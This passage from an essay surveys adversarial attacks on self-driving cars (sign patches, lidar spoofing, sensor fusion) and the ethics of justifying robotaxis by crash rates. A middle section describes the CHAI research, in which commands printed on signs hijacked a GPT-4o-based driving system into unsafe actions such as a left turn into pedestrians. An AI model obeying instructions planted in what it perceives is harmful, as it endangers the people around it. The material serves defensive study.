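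That network was a classifier, which receives a picture of a sign and decides what kind it is. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a street scene. Within months Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The dispute was partly about which result mattered, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) made the broader point that attacks which work on digital images often fail on physical objects. However, Gupta and Passerone describe a later attack, ShapeShifter, which used printed stop signs that a standard detector consistently misidentified.

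None of this showed what would happen in a car that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on such cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. They borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024, all with a driver-assistance feature that recognises signs and displays them to the driver. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. One car did both, so there were five functions to attack.

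The researchers reproduced RP2 (the method behind the 2017 stickers), SIB and FTE, three published attacks designed to hide a sign. Because the cars' software was secret, they prepared each attack against two publicly available models and hoped it would also work on the cars. Three attacks, two models and five functions gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

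| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. The two that worked did so on all three runs, and both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. None of the attacks worked on that car's speed-limit function. The attack with the best published record, which had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, failed every time.

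Most of the functions were immune to these attacks, and one was reliably vulnerable to two of them, so the 6.67% average does not mean that every car has a small chance of being deceived on each approach. The average understates the risk to anyone who owns the vulnerable model, and an attacker who can try several attacks in advance needs only one that works. However, three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

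### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to cars keeping signs in memory after they disappear from view, which earlier experiments had missed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested kept the detection until they had passed the spot, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps one for about three seconds at most.

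Suppose a car has *m* separate opportunities to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *x*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign the attack must succeed every time, since one correct detection is enough for the car to remember it. To fake a sign it need succeed only once. The probabilities are therefore

hiding: xᵐ  faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

An attack that works half the time at each of five moments would hide a sign on 3.1% of approaches and fake one on 96.9%. To hide a sign on even half of all approaches, the attack would have to work about 87% of the time at each moment.

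However, independence is a strong assumption, because the same patch in the same light will tend to work or fail alike at neighbouring moments. If all five moments always went the same way, hiding and faking would each succeed half the time. The true figures probably lie between this and the figures for independent moments.

When Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of these formulas to outdoor measurements on research models, the success rate of the RP2 attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They also compared a hiding attack and a faking attack from the same earlier paper. Against unfamiliar models, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and faking 64.2%.

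Sign memory cannot fully explain what happened on the rooftop. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled had it. If a patch works along the entire approach, the memory has nothing to store. The attacks may have failed on the other cars because attacks built for one model often do not work on another.

A robotaxi's detailed map is usually a stronger safeguard than this memory. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks, list missing map data as a condition for a misread sign to affect the car's plan. So in the invented case, either the robotaxi's map lacked the sign or its developer let the camera overrule the map. The map might lack a sign that is new or temporary, and a developer might let the camera overrule the map because a car that always trusted its map would ignore real changes to the road. A map is also less help against a fake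 sign, because a sign missing from the map could be a genuine addition.

### False objects in lidar

An attacker can deceive a lidar by sending it laser pulses timed to resemble reflections of its own. These false returns can make the lidar detect a vehicle that isn't there or miss a real one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks have worked on certain hardware but are hardest at close range, where they would be most dangerous. A real object within about five metres returns a dense cloud of points, while spoofing equipment can control only a limited number of points across a narrow angle. Newer sensors also make spoofing harder by randomising the timing of their pulses or giving them a recognisable signature.

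An attacker may also be able to make a car brake hard by faking a vehicle further away that seems to be moving towards the car's path. Tracking software can fill in the gaps between detections, and prediction software can extend the false vehicle's course into a collision. The attacker must keep up the deception steadily over many frames, but Zhang and colleagues present this as more feasible than faking an object at close range. They do not claim to have caused such a crash.

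An attacker can also deceive a lidar with mirrors instead of lasers. A lidar calculates distance correctly only if its pulse travels in a straight line. If the pulse bounces off a mirror, hits something and returns the same way, the lidar places that object behind the mirror, where there may be only empty road. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real obstacle so that no reflection returns. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced both errors in outdoor tests. False objects triggered emergency braking on an experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system.

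This is a system-level effect because the vehicle itself behaved unsafely. It is stronger evidence than a wrong label on a computer screen, but it comes from a research vehicle, and a commercial robotaxi may combine its sensors differently.

### Sensor fusion as a defence and a target

Sensor fusion is the most obvious protection against these attacks. If false pulses erase a van from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Fusion also hinders attacks on satellite positioning, because a car can compare the position it receives with data from its motion sensors, lidar and cameras.

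How much protection sensor fusion gives depends on how the software resolves disagreements between sensors. Suppose an attack has an independent 0.3 probability of deceiving each of two sensors. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, hiding a real object requires deceiving both, which happens 9% of the time, but a phantom object gets through 51% of the time. If the car accepts only objects that both sensors report, an attack hides a real object 51% of the time and creates a phantom 9% of the time. Real fusion software weighs evidence in subtler ways, but it still has to trade the risk of missing a real object against the risk of reacting to a false one.

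An attacker who understands how a vehicle combines its sensor data can exploit that method. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack in which carefully placed false lidar points dominate the combined result, and another that uses a physical object to evade detection by both the camera and the lidar. Khan and colleagues simulated a phantom pedestrian by adding matching false data to camera images and lidar recordings. They did not build equipment to produce such data on a street, so their simulation shows a weakness in the fusion software but does not establish that anyone could exploit it there.

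Fusion also gives uneven protection. Lidar and radar can both detect a cyclist, but the vehicle relies mostly on its camera to read the words on a sign. If someone alters a sign, the vehicle may have no second sensor to check the camera against, which is one reason the map matters so much at the stop sign.

Researchers have done surprisingly little testing of how sensor attacks affect a whole vehicle. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, only four targeted a system with sensor fusion. Among the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attacked fusion, only 15 included any real-world testing, and fewer still covered varied weather. Sixteen proposed a defence based on multiple sensors, but often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues say such tests are scarce because a realistic one needs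 a closed track, safety drivers and an expensive vehicle, and because companies rarely let outsiders study their fusion software.

Tests on simplified software probably overstate what many attacks would do to a complete car. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Apollo, the driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. Several published attacks target its neural network for predicting how other vehicles will move, but Apollo uses that network only when a vehicle is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. Another attack depends on the car predicting the movement of a parked vehicle, but Apollo would not try to make that prediction.

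The research could also understate the danger, because most researchers attack one sensor at a time, while a determined attacker might combine methods that nobody has yet tested together. The review by Zhang and colleagues also leaves out end-to-end driving and systems built on large general-purpose models, so its account of where errors stop may not hold for them.

### Text that a driving model obeys

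Vision-language models bring a new weakness because they can treat words in a scene as instructions. This is similar to prompt injection in chatbots, where text in a document or web page overrides the user's request. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) extended this attack to the street by putting commands on signs. People can read these words, unlike the patches on a stop sign, but a human driver would see no reason to obey them.

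Their driving tests used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the surrounding scene and then asks it for an action. The model was OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, and the scenes were photographs from real driving with the signs added digitally. The attack produced the intended action in 81.8% of trials. The rate was 81.9% on photographs that the researchers had not used to develop the signs, compared with 2.1% when no sign was present.

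With a smaller open model, InternVL, the success rate on new photographs was about 51%, but InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer 33% of the time without any attack. The signs therefore made much less difference to it than to GPT-4o.

The examples in the paper are more troubling than the averages. In one, the system correctly braked while pedestrians crossed in front of it. After a sign was added to the scene, it chose an unsafe left turn, although it still identified the pedestrians. The researchers did not measure how often the system identifies pedestrians but still makes an unsafe decision. Unlike the failure at the altered stop sign, where the system misses something and then plans sensibly from a false description, this failure can occur when the description is largely right. An investigator who checked only whether the log listed every pedestrian would not detect it.

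The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car in a university building, with a second robot car blocking its way. GPT-4o's output was to go forward in 87.8% of trials when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it was off to the side, compared with 4.3% with no sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe.

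These results do not transfer directly to a deployed robotaxi. The road tests used still photographs, and nothing moved in response to the model's answer. One off-the-shelf model made the decision without lidar, a detailed map or an independent check on the chosen action. In a Waymo, a sign would have to influence the final plan despite the other sensors and the layer that checks each trajectory. Nobody outside the company can say how often that would happen, and it can't be estimated from an 81.8% success rate against DriveLM.

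Ignoring all text would be a poor defence, because a car has to understand temporary signs and the people who hold them at roadworks. Those people cannot all carry a digital signature that proves their authority. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must instead judge whether an instruction suits the situation. A human driver does this when a sign says to go but a pedestrian is in the way. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team plans to work on this kind of defence and on ways to authenticate text.

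### From a misreading to an injury

For the altered stop sign to make the car run the stop, the patches must work long enough that the camera never reliably detects the sign, the map must fail to supply it, and the planner must continue. Even then, the car has only broken a traffic rule. In their analysis of how attacks spread through a vehicle, Zhang and colleagues link sign misreadings to rule violations, and link collisions only to attacks such as hiding an object in the car's path.

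The difference matters because the patches don't hide the cyclist. Camera, lidar and radar can each detect a bicycle, and the car should brake for it whether or not there is a stop sign. At 25 miles per hour, with half a second of delay and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 14.5 metres to stop. If the cyclist comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in time. If a parked van hides the cyclist until they are 10 metres away, the car will still be doing about 18 miles per hour when it reaches them.

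The invented crash is therefore most plausible at a junction with poor visibility, which is also where a stop sign is most useful. The misreading might do further damage if it makes the software treat the car as having priority. The software may then predict that the cyclist will give way, and brake the car later than it otherwise would.

Attacks that hide an obstacle remove braking as the last safeguard, since the car cannot brake for something it does not detect. They are harder to carry out, because the obstacle has to stay hidden from several sensors long enough, at close range, while the car is moving.

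Phantom objects lead to injury differently. Emergency braking usually protects people, but here it creates the danger. A car that stops suddenly for nothing may be hit from behind, and one that stays stopped may cause others to swerve, as happened in the accidental stop near the Golden Gate Bridge. Sign memory makes some false stops easier to produce than missed signs. The easier attack will often do less harm, though probably not on a fast road. Expected harm depends on how likely the whole sequence is to be completed and how severe the outcome is.

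### The record on public roads

Research has shown that these attacks can deceive commercial sign-recognition systems and make an experimental vehicle brake unnecessarily, but not that one has injured anybody on a public road. The reviews by Zhang and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues cover experiments, so they cannot settle whether an attack has ever caused a real crash. Gupta and Passerone mention two fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test vehicle in Arizona, but they cite them as signs that vision systems lack robustness and do not attribute either to an attacker.

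The lack of an established case is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because such attacks can be hard to recognise afterwards. Someone can remove a patch or sign before investigators arrive, and false laser pulses leave nothing at the scene. The car's log may show only that it failed to detect a stop sign, which also happens without an attack.

An investigator with the original camera images could digitally remove the patches and run the same version of the software again. If the software recognised the clean sign but missed the altered one across the frames from the approach, that would be good evidence that the patches caused the misreading. Further runs that included the map and the other sensors could show whether the misreading changed what the car did. To show that somebody intended the misreading, the investigator would still need evidence from outside the car, such as the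 patches themselves or footage of the person who put them there.

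## How the possibility of attack changes the crash-reduction argument

Gill, Harshith and Jothimani's *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) is mostly a technical study of how to fool an image classifier, but one paragraph near the end raises a moral problem about automated vehicles. Gill and colleagues write that these vehicles are easy to justify when people expect them to reduce accidents dramatically. But people judge such systems on the assumption that almost everyone acts in good faith, and the "ethical calculus" changes when someone attacks the systems. They ask whether society can give these systems responsibility for human lives if a knowledgeable person can influence them so easily.

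In 2023, Gill and colleagues saw little cause for concern because learned systems had only a limited role in the real world. That reasoning is already outdated for robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, twice the distance in the IIHS study.

Gill and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Accountability", a word they use loosely to mean something like living up to expectations. The problem also affects accountability in the stricter sense, because Waymo answers for its cars largely by citing crash rates, and some officials encourage this. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he argues that people should judge automated vehicles by data from millions of miles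 and ask for progress, not perfection, as they did with seat belts and airbags. But attackers don't try to make seat belts fail, so a seat belt's safety record is a much better guide to its future performance than an automated vehicle's is.

### Where the assumption enters the argument

Gill and colleagues do not set out their reasoning in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. The case for automated vehicles rests on the expectation that they will crash less than human drivers.
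2. That expectation comes from driving in which almost nobody tried to make the vehicles fail.
3. A person with the right knowledge can make a vehicle fail, using something that other people would not notice or would not find suspicious.
4. The number of people who do this in future need not resemble the number who did it in the past.
5. So the expected reduction in crashes, and the justification that depends on it, is less certain than the crash record suggests.

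The argument is weak on how easily an attacker can make a vehicle fail. Gill and colleagues experimented only on Inception v3, an image classifier made by Google, with full access to its inner workings and only 20 images at each setting. For driving, they rely on the 2017 attack that used stickers on stop signs. When Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on production cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. That failure rate may not last, since *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a newer attack that made cars display a false sign in 97% of runs on two commercial systems. Neither test involved a robotaxi. The argument requires only that some attacks work on some cars and that an attacker can find out which.

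Most of the crash-reduction argument still holds if attacks are possible. Human drivers cause just as much harm, and robotaxis have crashed less often. If someone deceived a Waymo between 2021 and 2024 and caused a serious enough crash, that crash should be among the 64 that the IIHS counted. Even if attackers had caused all 64, the cars would still have crashed 68% less often than human drivers. But the possibility of attack casts doubt on the forecast that this advantage will last. It may also cast doubt on the moral premise that a net reduction in harm is enough, if malicious harm differs from accidental harm in some way that matters.

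### Why past crashes are a poor guide to attacks

A crash rate is an average over many kinds of situation. It can be written as

a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

where each *w* is how often a kind of situation comes up per mile, and the *a* beside it is the chance that the car crashes when it does. In ordinary traffic the frequencies depend on the weather, the roads and other people's habits. None of these change in order to exploit the car's weaknesses. An attacker looks for a situation in which the car is likely to crash and then creates it on purpose. A car can therefore have an excellent average and still fail every time in a situation that almost never arises by chance.

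Suppose one arrangement of patches always makes a car miss a stop sign, and an equivalent pattern would occur by chance once in ten billion miles. The chance that it would have appeared in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles is less than 3%. Waymo's record would therefore almost certainly look the same whether or not its cars had this weakness, even though anyone who knew the arrangement could print it in an afternoon.

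Past mileage can help predict the rate of injuries from attacks only if future attackers behave like past ones. There is no established case of an injury from a sensor attack in those 271 million miles, so on that assumption, the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths implies that the rate should be below one per 90 million miles. But a larger fleet gives attackers more targets, a published method saves them work, and one well-publicised success could inspire others within days.

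Attackers also adapt to repairs, whereas floods do not change when Waymo corrects its software to stay out of flooded streets. Gill and colleagues describe how developers can train a model on adversarial images to make it harder to fool, but note that an attacker with more computing power still seems able to find weaknesses. Hiding the model is only a partial defence, because the attacker can train a substitute and use it to develop the attack.

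The crash record still provides some evidence about how often a misreading leads to a crash, because a robotaxi that has reliably braked for cyclists in ordinary traffic will probably brake for one at the altered stop sign too. It provides very little evidence about how many people will try to deceive the car.

### How many attacks would cancel the gain

Let *M* be the distance a fleet drives, in millions of miles, and let *h* and *a* be the crashes per million miles of human drivers and automated vehicles when nobody is attacking them. Let *N* be the number of attempted attacks, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the average number of crashes per success. Then

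net crashes avoided = M(h − a) − Npc.

Teoh and colleagues found 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo. Almost all of those crashes were accidents, so the rates can be used as estimates of *h* and *a*. Over 100 million miles, the difference is 278 crashes avoided, or roughly 244 to 305 within the study's margin of error. If 2 in 30 attempted attacks succeeded and each success caused one crash, 4,170 attempts would cancel the whole gain. The same study implies 121 fewer injury crashes over that distance, and 1,815 attempts would cancel that reduction if every resulting crash injured someone.

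| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Crashes per success | Attempts that cancel 278 avoided crashes | Attempts that cancel 121 avoided injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 30 | 1 | 4,170 | 1,815 |
| Certain | 1 | 278 | 121 |
| 2 in 30 | 1 in 50 | 208,500 | 90,750 |
| Certain | 1 in 50 | 13,900 | 6,050 |

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many people will attack robotaxis. Wang and colleagues' figure of 2 in 30 applies to an attacker who picks a method blindly, but one who first tests methods on the same model of car may succeed nearly every time.

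The assumption that every successful attack causes a crash errs in the other direction. A car that runs a stop sign will often meet nobody, and it can still brake if it does. One crash per 50 successful attacks is a guess, but it is probably more accurate, and it requires 50 times as many attempts.

The formula counts an attempt each time one car approaches one altered scene, so a sign with an adversarial patch that 40 robotaxis pass in a day produces 40 attempts. At that rate, 4,170 attempts would require about 104 signs altered for a day each, or one sign left unrepaired for more than three months.

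Isolated attacks would not come close to cancelling Waymo's reduction in crashes. Its cars now cover 100 million miles in about six months. At that mileage, attackers would have to cause about three crashes every two days to cancel the reduction, and there is no established case of an attack causing even one.

The margin is much smaller for a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers. A fleet with 10% fewer crashes would avoid about 41 crashes over the same distance. If 2 in 30 attacks succeed and each success causes a crash, 609 attempts would cancel that benefit. Kalra and Groves's case for releasing cars as soon as they are 10% safer therefore depends much more on people acting in good faith than the case for keeping Waymo's cars on the road does.

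### When many cars fail together

A single flaw that made 278 cars crash at once would do as much damage as all those separate attacks. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026. If that is roughly the size of the fleet, a failure that crashed one car in fourteen would cancel half a year's gain. That proportion stays the same as the fleet grows, provided each car drives as much as before, because the number of crashes prevented grows in proportion to the number of cars.

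Many robotaxis have already failed at the same time, though not because of an attack. On 31 March 2026, cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. Police said the stoppages began at 20:57 and gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Baidu had more than 500 in the city, according to TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me*, so about a fifth of the fleet may have failed.

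Police reported no injuries, although TechRadar mentions reports of collisions. The doors opened, but GDN Online notes that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. One passenger, whose account appears in The Republic, read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out alone after pressing the emergency button and hearing that help was on its way.

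Wuhan is good evidence that robotaxi failures are not always independent of one another. It is much weaker evidence that a common flaw could make hundreds of cars crash, because these cars stopped. That is roughly what a Level 4 car should do when its system breaks down, although it should avoid stopping in a fast lane if possible. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco also brought many Waymos to a halt. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that robotaxis have also blocked traffic in San Antonio, Los Angeles and Atlanta.

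In a sensor attack, a pattern that deceives one car will probably deceive others running the same learned system, so an attacker can reuse it, but someone still has to put it up in each place. The failures would be spread over hours or days, which gives the operator a chance to notice and pull the cars off the road. Software intrusion doesn't require putting anything up and could reach a whole fleet at once. It is therefore more likely to crash 278 cars at the same moment, while altered signs are more likely to cause a string of similar crashes.

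Rare, correlated failures hardly change the average number of crashes, which makes them easy to overlook. At Waymo's rate, 100 million miles would produce about 128 crashes. If these were independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much the total varies, would be about 11. Adding a 1% chance of an event that causes 1,000 crashes raises the expected total by only 10, and the fleet still has 268 fewer crashes on average than human drivers would. But the standard deviation rises to about 100. The fleet could drive that distance five times and still have a 95% chance of never experiencing the event, so not having seen one would be little reassurance.

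### Human drivers can be deceived too

A defender might reply that attackers can deceive human drivers as well. Someone can steal a stop sign, put up a false diversion or shine a bright light into a driver's eyes. If such attacks count against robotaxis, they should also count against the drivers whom robotaxis replace. This is right, and the formula needs another term:

net crashes avoided = M(h − a) − (Nₐpₐcₐ − Nₕpₕcₕ).

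The small letters distinguish attacks on automated vehicles from attacks on human drivers over the same distance. Attacks now reduce the benefit only to the extent that they cause more harm when aimed at automated vehicles than at human drivers. If attacks on human drivers caused more harm, counting attacks would strengthen the case for robotaxis.

Some attacks probably deceive humans more easily than autonomous vehicles. If someone steals a stop sign, a driver new to the area has no way of knowing it was there, but a robotaxi may still have it on its map. Adversarial patches, however, deceive software more easily. Gill and colleagues made a classifier confidently label a photograph of apples as a cello, though a person would still see apples. This difference also affects how long an attack lasts. Residents will soon report a missing stop sign because it endangers them too, but a sign that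 only software misreads may stay up for weeks because people see it as a slightly vandalised stop sign.

The number of vehicles that share a weakness also matters. The same trick is more likely to work on many robotaxis running the same software than on many human drivers, but a developer that finds the flaw can correct it in every car at once. The correction may not work, however. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones again after the company had made corrections, even though nobody was trying to defeat those corrections.

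Shared software also makes repeated attacks cheaper. If it costs *F* to develop an attack and *k* to carry it out once, the cost per crash over *N* attempts is

(F + Nk) / Npc.

Suppose, for illustration, that developing an attack costs $20,000, each attempt costs $20 and one attempt in 50 causes a crash. The attacker's average cost per crash is then $11,000 after 100 attempts and $1,100 after 10,000. Stealing stop signs requires no development, so it starts out cheaper, but the thief has to unbolt every sign and the theft is easy to see.

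Whether someone would attack a robotaxi depends on their motive as well as the cost. Someone who only wants to hurt a particular cyclist has easier methods, such as driving into them. Deceiving a robotaxi is more attractive to someone who wants to be far away when the crash happens, or who wants to discredit the company. There are presumably few such people, and robotaxis have many cameras that may film them carrying out the attack. But public attention to robotaxis makes discrediting them more rewarding, so the number of potential attackers could grow along with the fleet.

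### Whether malicious harm should count for more

So far each crash has counted the same, whatever its cause, which seems right as far as the injury goes. A cyclist's broken leg is just as bad whether the car missed the stop sign because an attacker put patches on it or because leaves covered it. A regulator who counted malicious injuries double would have to prefer 100 accidental injuries to 60 malicious ones, and would struggle to justify that choice to the 40 additional people injured.

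A decision about whether to allow robotaxis has to consider what will foreseeably happen if they are allowed, including attacks. One could argue that malicious harm should count for less because the attacker is to blame, but cities light dark streets to prevent muggings even though the muggers are at fault. If a type of vehicle makes it easy to injure people from a distance, that is a reason against allowing it, even when most of the blame lies with the attacker.

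One reason to worry more about a malicious crash than an accidental one is that an attacker can choose the victims. Robotaxis may then no longer lower everyone's chances of injury. If an attacker puts adversarial patches on the signs around one school or place of worship, people there could face more danger than they did from human drivers, even while the city as a whole becomes safer.

A successful attack also makes further attacks more likely, because other people then know that the method works. A freak accident leaves the chance of another about the same. A regulator may therefore be right to respond more forcefully to a first malicious crash than to an accident that did the same damage. Fear also does harm if it keeps people at home or leads them back to driving themselves. These further harms belong in the calculation, but once they are included, giving the injury itself extra weight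 would count them twice.

Many people would not reason this way. *How safe is safe enough* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) discusses research on "betrayal aversion", an especially strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect. In one experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, people awarded larger punitive damages to victims of a fire started by a smoke alarm than to victims of one started by a refrigerator. In another, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a further 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, they accepted almost twice the risk to avoid betrayal.

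Neither experiment involved an attacker, but people may react similarly if an attacker turns a robotaxi against a cyclist, because companies promote robotaxis as a safety improvement. The review *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* reports that people judge a risk by how familiar and controllable it is and whether it could be catastrophic, as well as by its probability. These findings help to predict how the public would respond to an attack, but they are a poor reason to choose the option that injures more people, just as betrayal aversion is a poor reason to choose the worse vaccine.

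### Public confidence as a condition

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) included public reactions in the justification of automated driving. A former constitutional judge led its 14 members, who were appointed by the transport minister and included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The second of its 20 rules resembles the crash-reduction argument, since it allows governments to license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the Commission calls a "positive balance of risks". Rule 3 adds that unavoidable remaining risks are no obstacle if the balance is positive.

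Under Rule 14, automated driving is justifiable only to the extent that conceivable attacks do not cause such harm that they "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". Because the rule covers conceivable attacks, a government cannot satisfy it merely by pointing out that no attack has happened yet. The rule covers innate weaknesses of the system as well as manipulation of its software, so it seems broad enough to include a learned system that misreads a patched sign.

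It is odd to make a technology's justification depend on people's confidence in it. People can lose confidence over an incident that hurt nobody and go back to a more dangerous way of travelling. A government might also meet this condition by keeping attacks secret. Worse, anyone who wanted to stop automated driving could remove its justification with a sufficiently frightening attack, even if robotaxis were still preventing more injuries than they caused.

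The rule makes more sense as a limit on the worst case. A requirement for a positive balance of risks would, on its own, permit the fleet that avoids 268 crashes on average but has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 at once. Rule 14 might forbid it, because most people cannot avoid the roads, and a disaster of that size could change how a whole society travels. On this reading, public confidence is a rough measure of how large a disaster a society can absorb. The measure is very rough because the Commission gives no threshold and no method for estimating how an attack would affect public confidence.

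The Commission reasons similarly about wider dependence on technology. It accepts that digital traffic control makes road transport more vulnerable to accidental failure and to hacking, and thinks this is justifiable "in utilitarian terms" as long as the risks are low. It also asks manufacturers and the state to do more for cyber security. Under Rule 13, central control of all vehicles is ethically questionable unless it can safely rule out manipulation. The Commission wants stronger protection when a single attack can reach more vehicles, which is sensible because a good average safety record reveals little about the risk of many vehicles failing together.

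Real incidents have damaged confidence, though perhaps not for long. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla. *Public acceptance and perception of autonomous vehicles* (Othman, 2021) describes an analysis of Twitter posts in the three days before and after news of a crash. Positive sentiment fell by almost half, while negative sentiment fell only slightly. Enthusiasts seem to have gone quiet, but three days is too short to tell whether they changed their minds. Waymo has since expanded to many more cities. These were also reactions to automated cars, while Rule 14 concerns road transport as a whole.

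Governments can also react strongly to incidents that injure no one. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. A calculation based on injuries would give the event almost no weight.

### How safe people want automated vehicles to be

In three American studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff and colleagues measured how safe people require self-driving cars to be. In the first, 1,745 people stated the lowest safety at which they would accept a ride, either from a self-driving car or from a human driver working for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Participants also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who thought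 they were safer drivers required the self-driving car to be safer too.

The second study, with 896 people, used ranks instead of percentages of accidents because the original scale had not let participants rate themselves as worse than average. Most participants placed themselves among the safest quarter of drivers, and they again demanded more from a self-driving car than from a human driver.

The third study tested whether correcting people's inflated view of their own driving would make them less demanding about safety. Half of its 1,925 participants learned that most people overrate their own abilities. This group ranked themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also became more willing to accept a human driver, but not significantly more willing to accept an automated one. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79%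 of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

The respondents were imagining a service that hardly any of them had used, so their actual behaviour could be quite different. In addition, the questions were about accepting a ride, and someone who refuses to get into a robotaxi may still be content to share the road with one, or the reverse.

None of the questions mentioned attacks, so the thresholds may depend on the good-faith assumption too. Participants may have set such high thresholds because they were already allowing for sabotage and other dangers that accident figures leave out. Or they may have assumed good faith, and would have set the thresholds even higher if told about the altered stop sign. The studies cannot show which explanation is correct.

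### Reactions to a hacked car

Surveys suggest that people think about hacking, at least when asked. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* describes a 2015 internet survey of 5,000 people from 100 countries, who were worried about software hacking, legal questions and safety. *Understanding Autonomous Shuttle Adoption Intention* lists hacking among the main reasons people give for not wanting to use automated vehicles. We cannot infer from these worries what anyone would do during an attack. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) still found no studies of trust that could help people respond well to one.

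Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, put drivers in that position. They recruited 38 people for a simulated motorway drive, and 37 finished. The car drove itself, but participants could take control whenever they liked. While it drove, they searched for words in a printed grid, which kept their eyes off the road. During one drive, as the car began to overtake, its screen showed a message addressed to the participant by name, demanding £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. This fake attack never affected how the car drove. During another drive, the turn signals silently failed, and a third drive had no fault.

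Nine people took control after the ransom message and six after the silent fault, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody took control when there was no fault. After the ransom message, 24 people went back to their word search, compared with 32 after the silent fault, a statistically significant difference. But participants' ratings of their trust in the car did not differ significantly between the three drives.

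Most people let a visibly hacked car keep driving, though some watched it more closely. Those who intervened steered less steadily than the automation, and one crashed about four seconds after the ransom message appeared. In that case the car was still driving properly, and the danger came from the driver's response to the attack.

A passenger in the back of a Level 4 robotaxi cannot respond in this way, and in the stop-sign case would have no message to respond to. The experiment also involved drivers inside the car, while much of the harm from an attack on a robotaxi could fall on people outside it. The cyclist at the junction could not have known that anyone had tampered with the car's view of the sign, so would have had no reason to wait.

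## Harm-weighing in unavoidable crashes, and how false inputs exploit it

The robotaxi at the altered stop sign could have stopped for the cyclist, but it did not detect the need to. In harder cases, the car cannot avoid a crash but can still affect who gets hurt. A harm-weighing rule selects a manoeuvre by comparing the expected harms of the available options. Most of the debate about these rules concerns whose harm should count, and how much. But the rule uses sensor data, so someone who can falsify that data may be able to control which manoeuvre the car makes.

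### What the car would calculate

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote down a simple version of such a moral calculus. For a manoeuvre *X* with possible outcomes *x*,

expected harm of X = Σ s(x) P(x | X),

where *s* is the severity of an outcome and *P* is its probability if the car chooses that manoeuvre. The car picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

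Goodall applies this to a car on a two-lane bridge as an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus swerves back but otherwise causes a severe crash.

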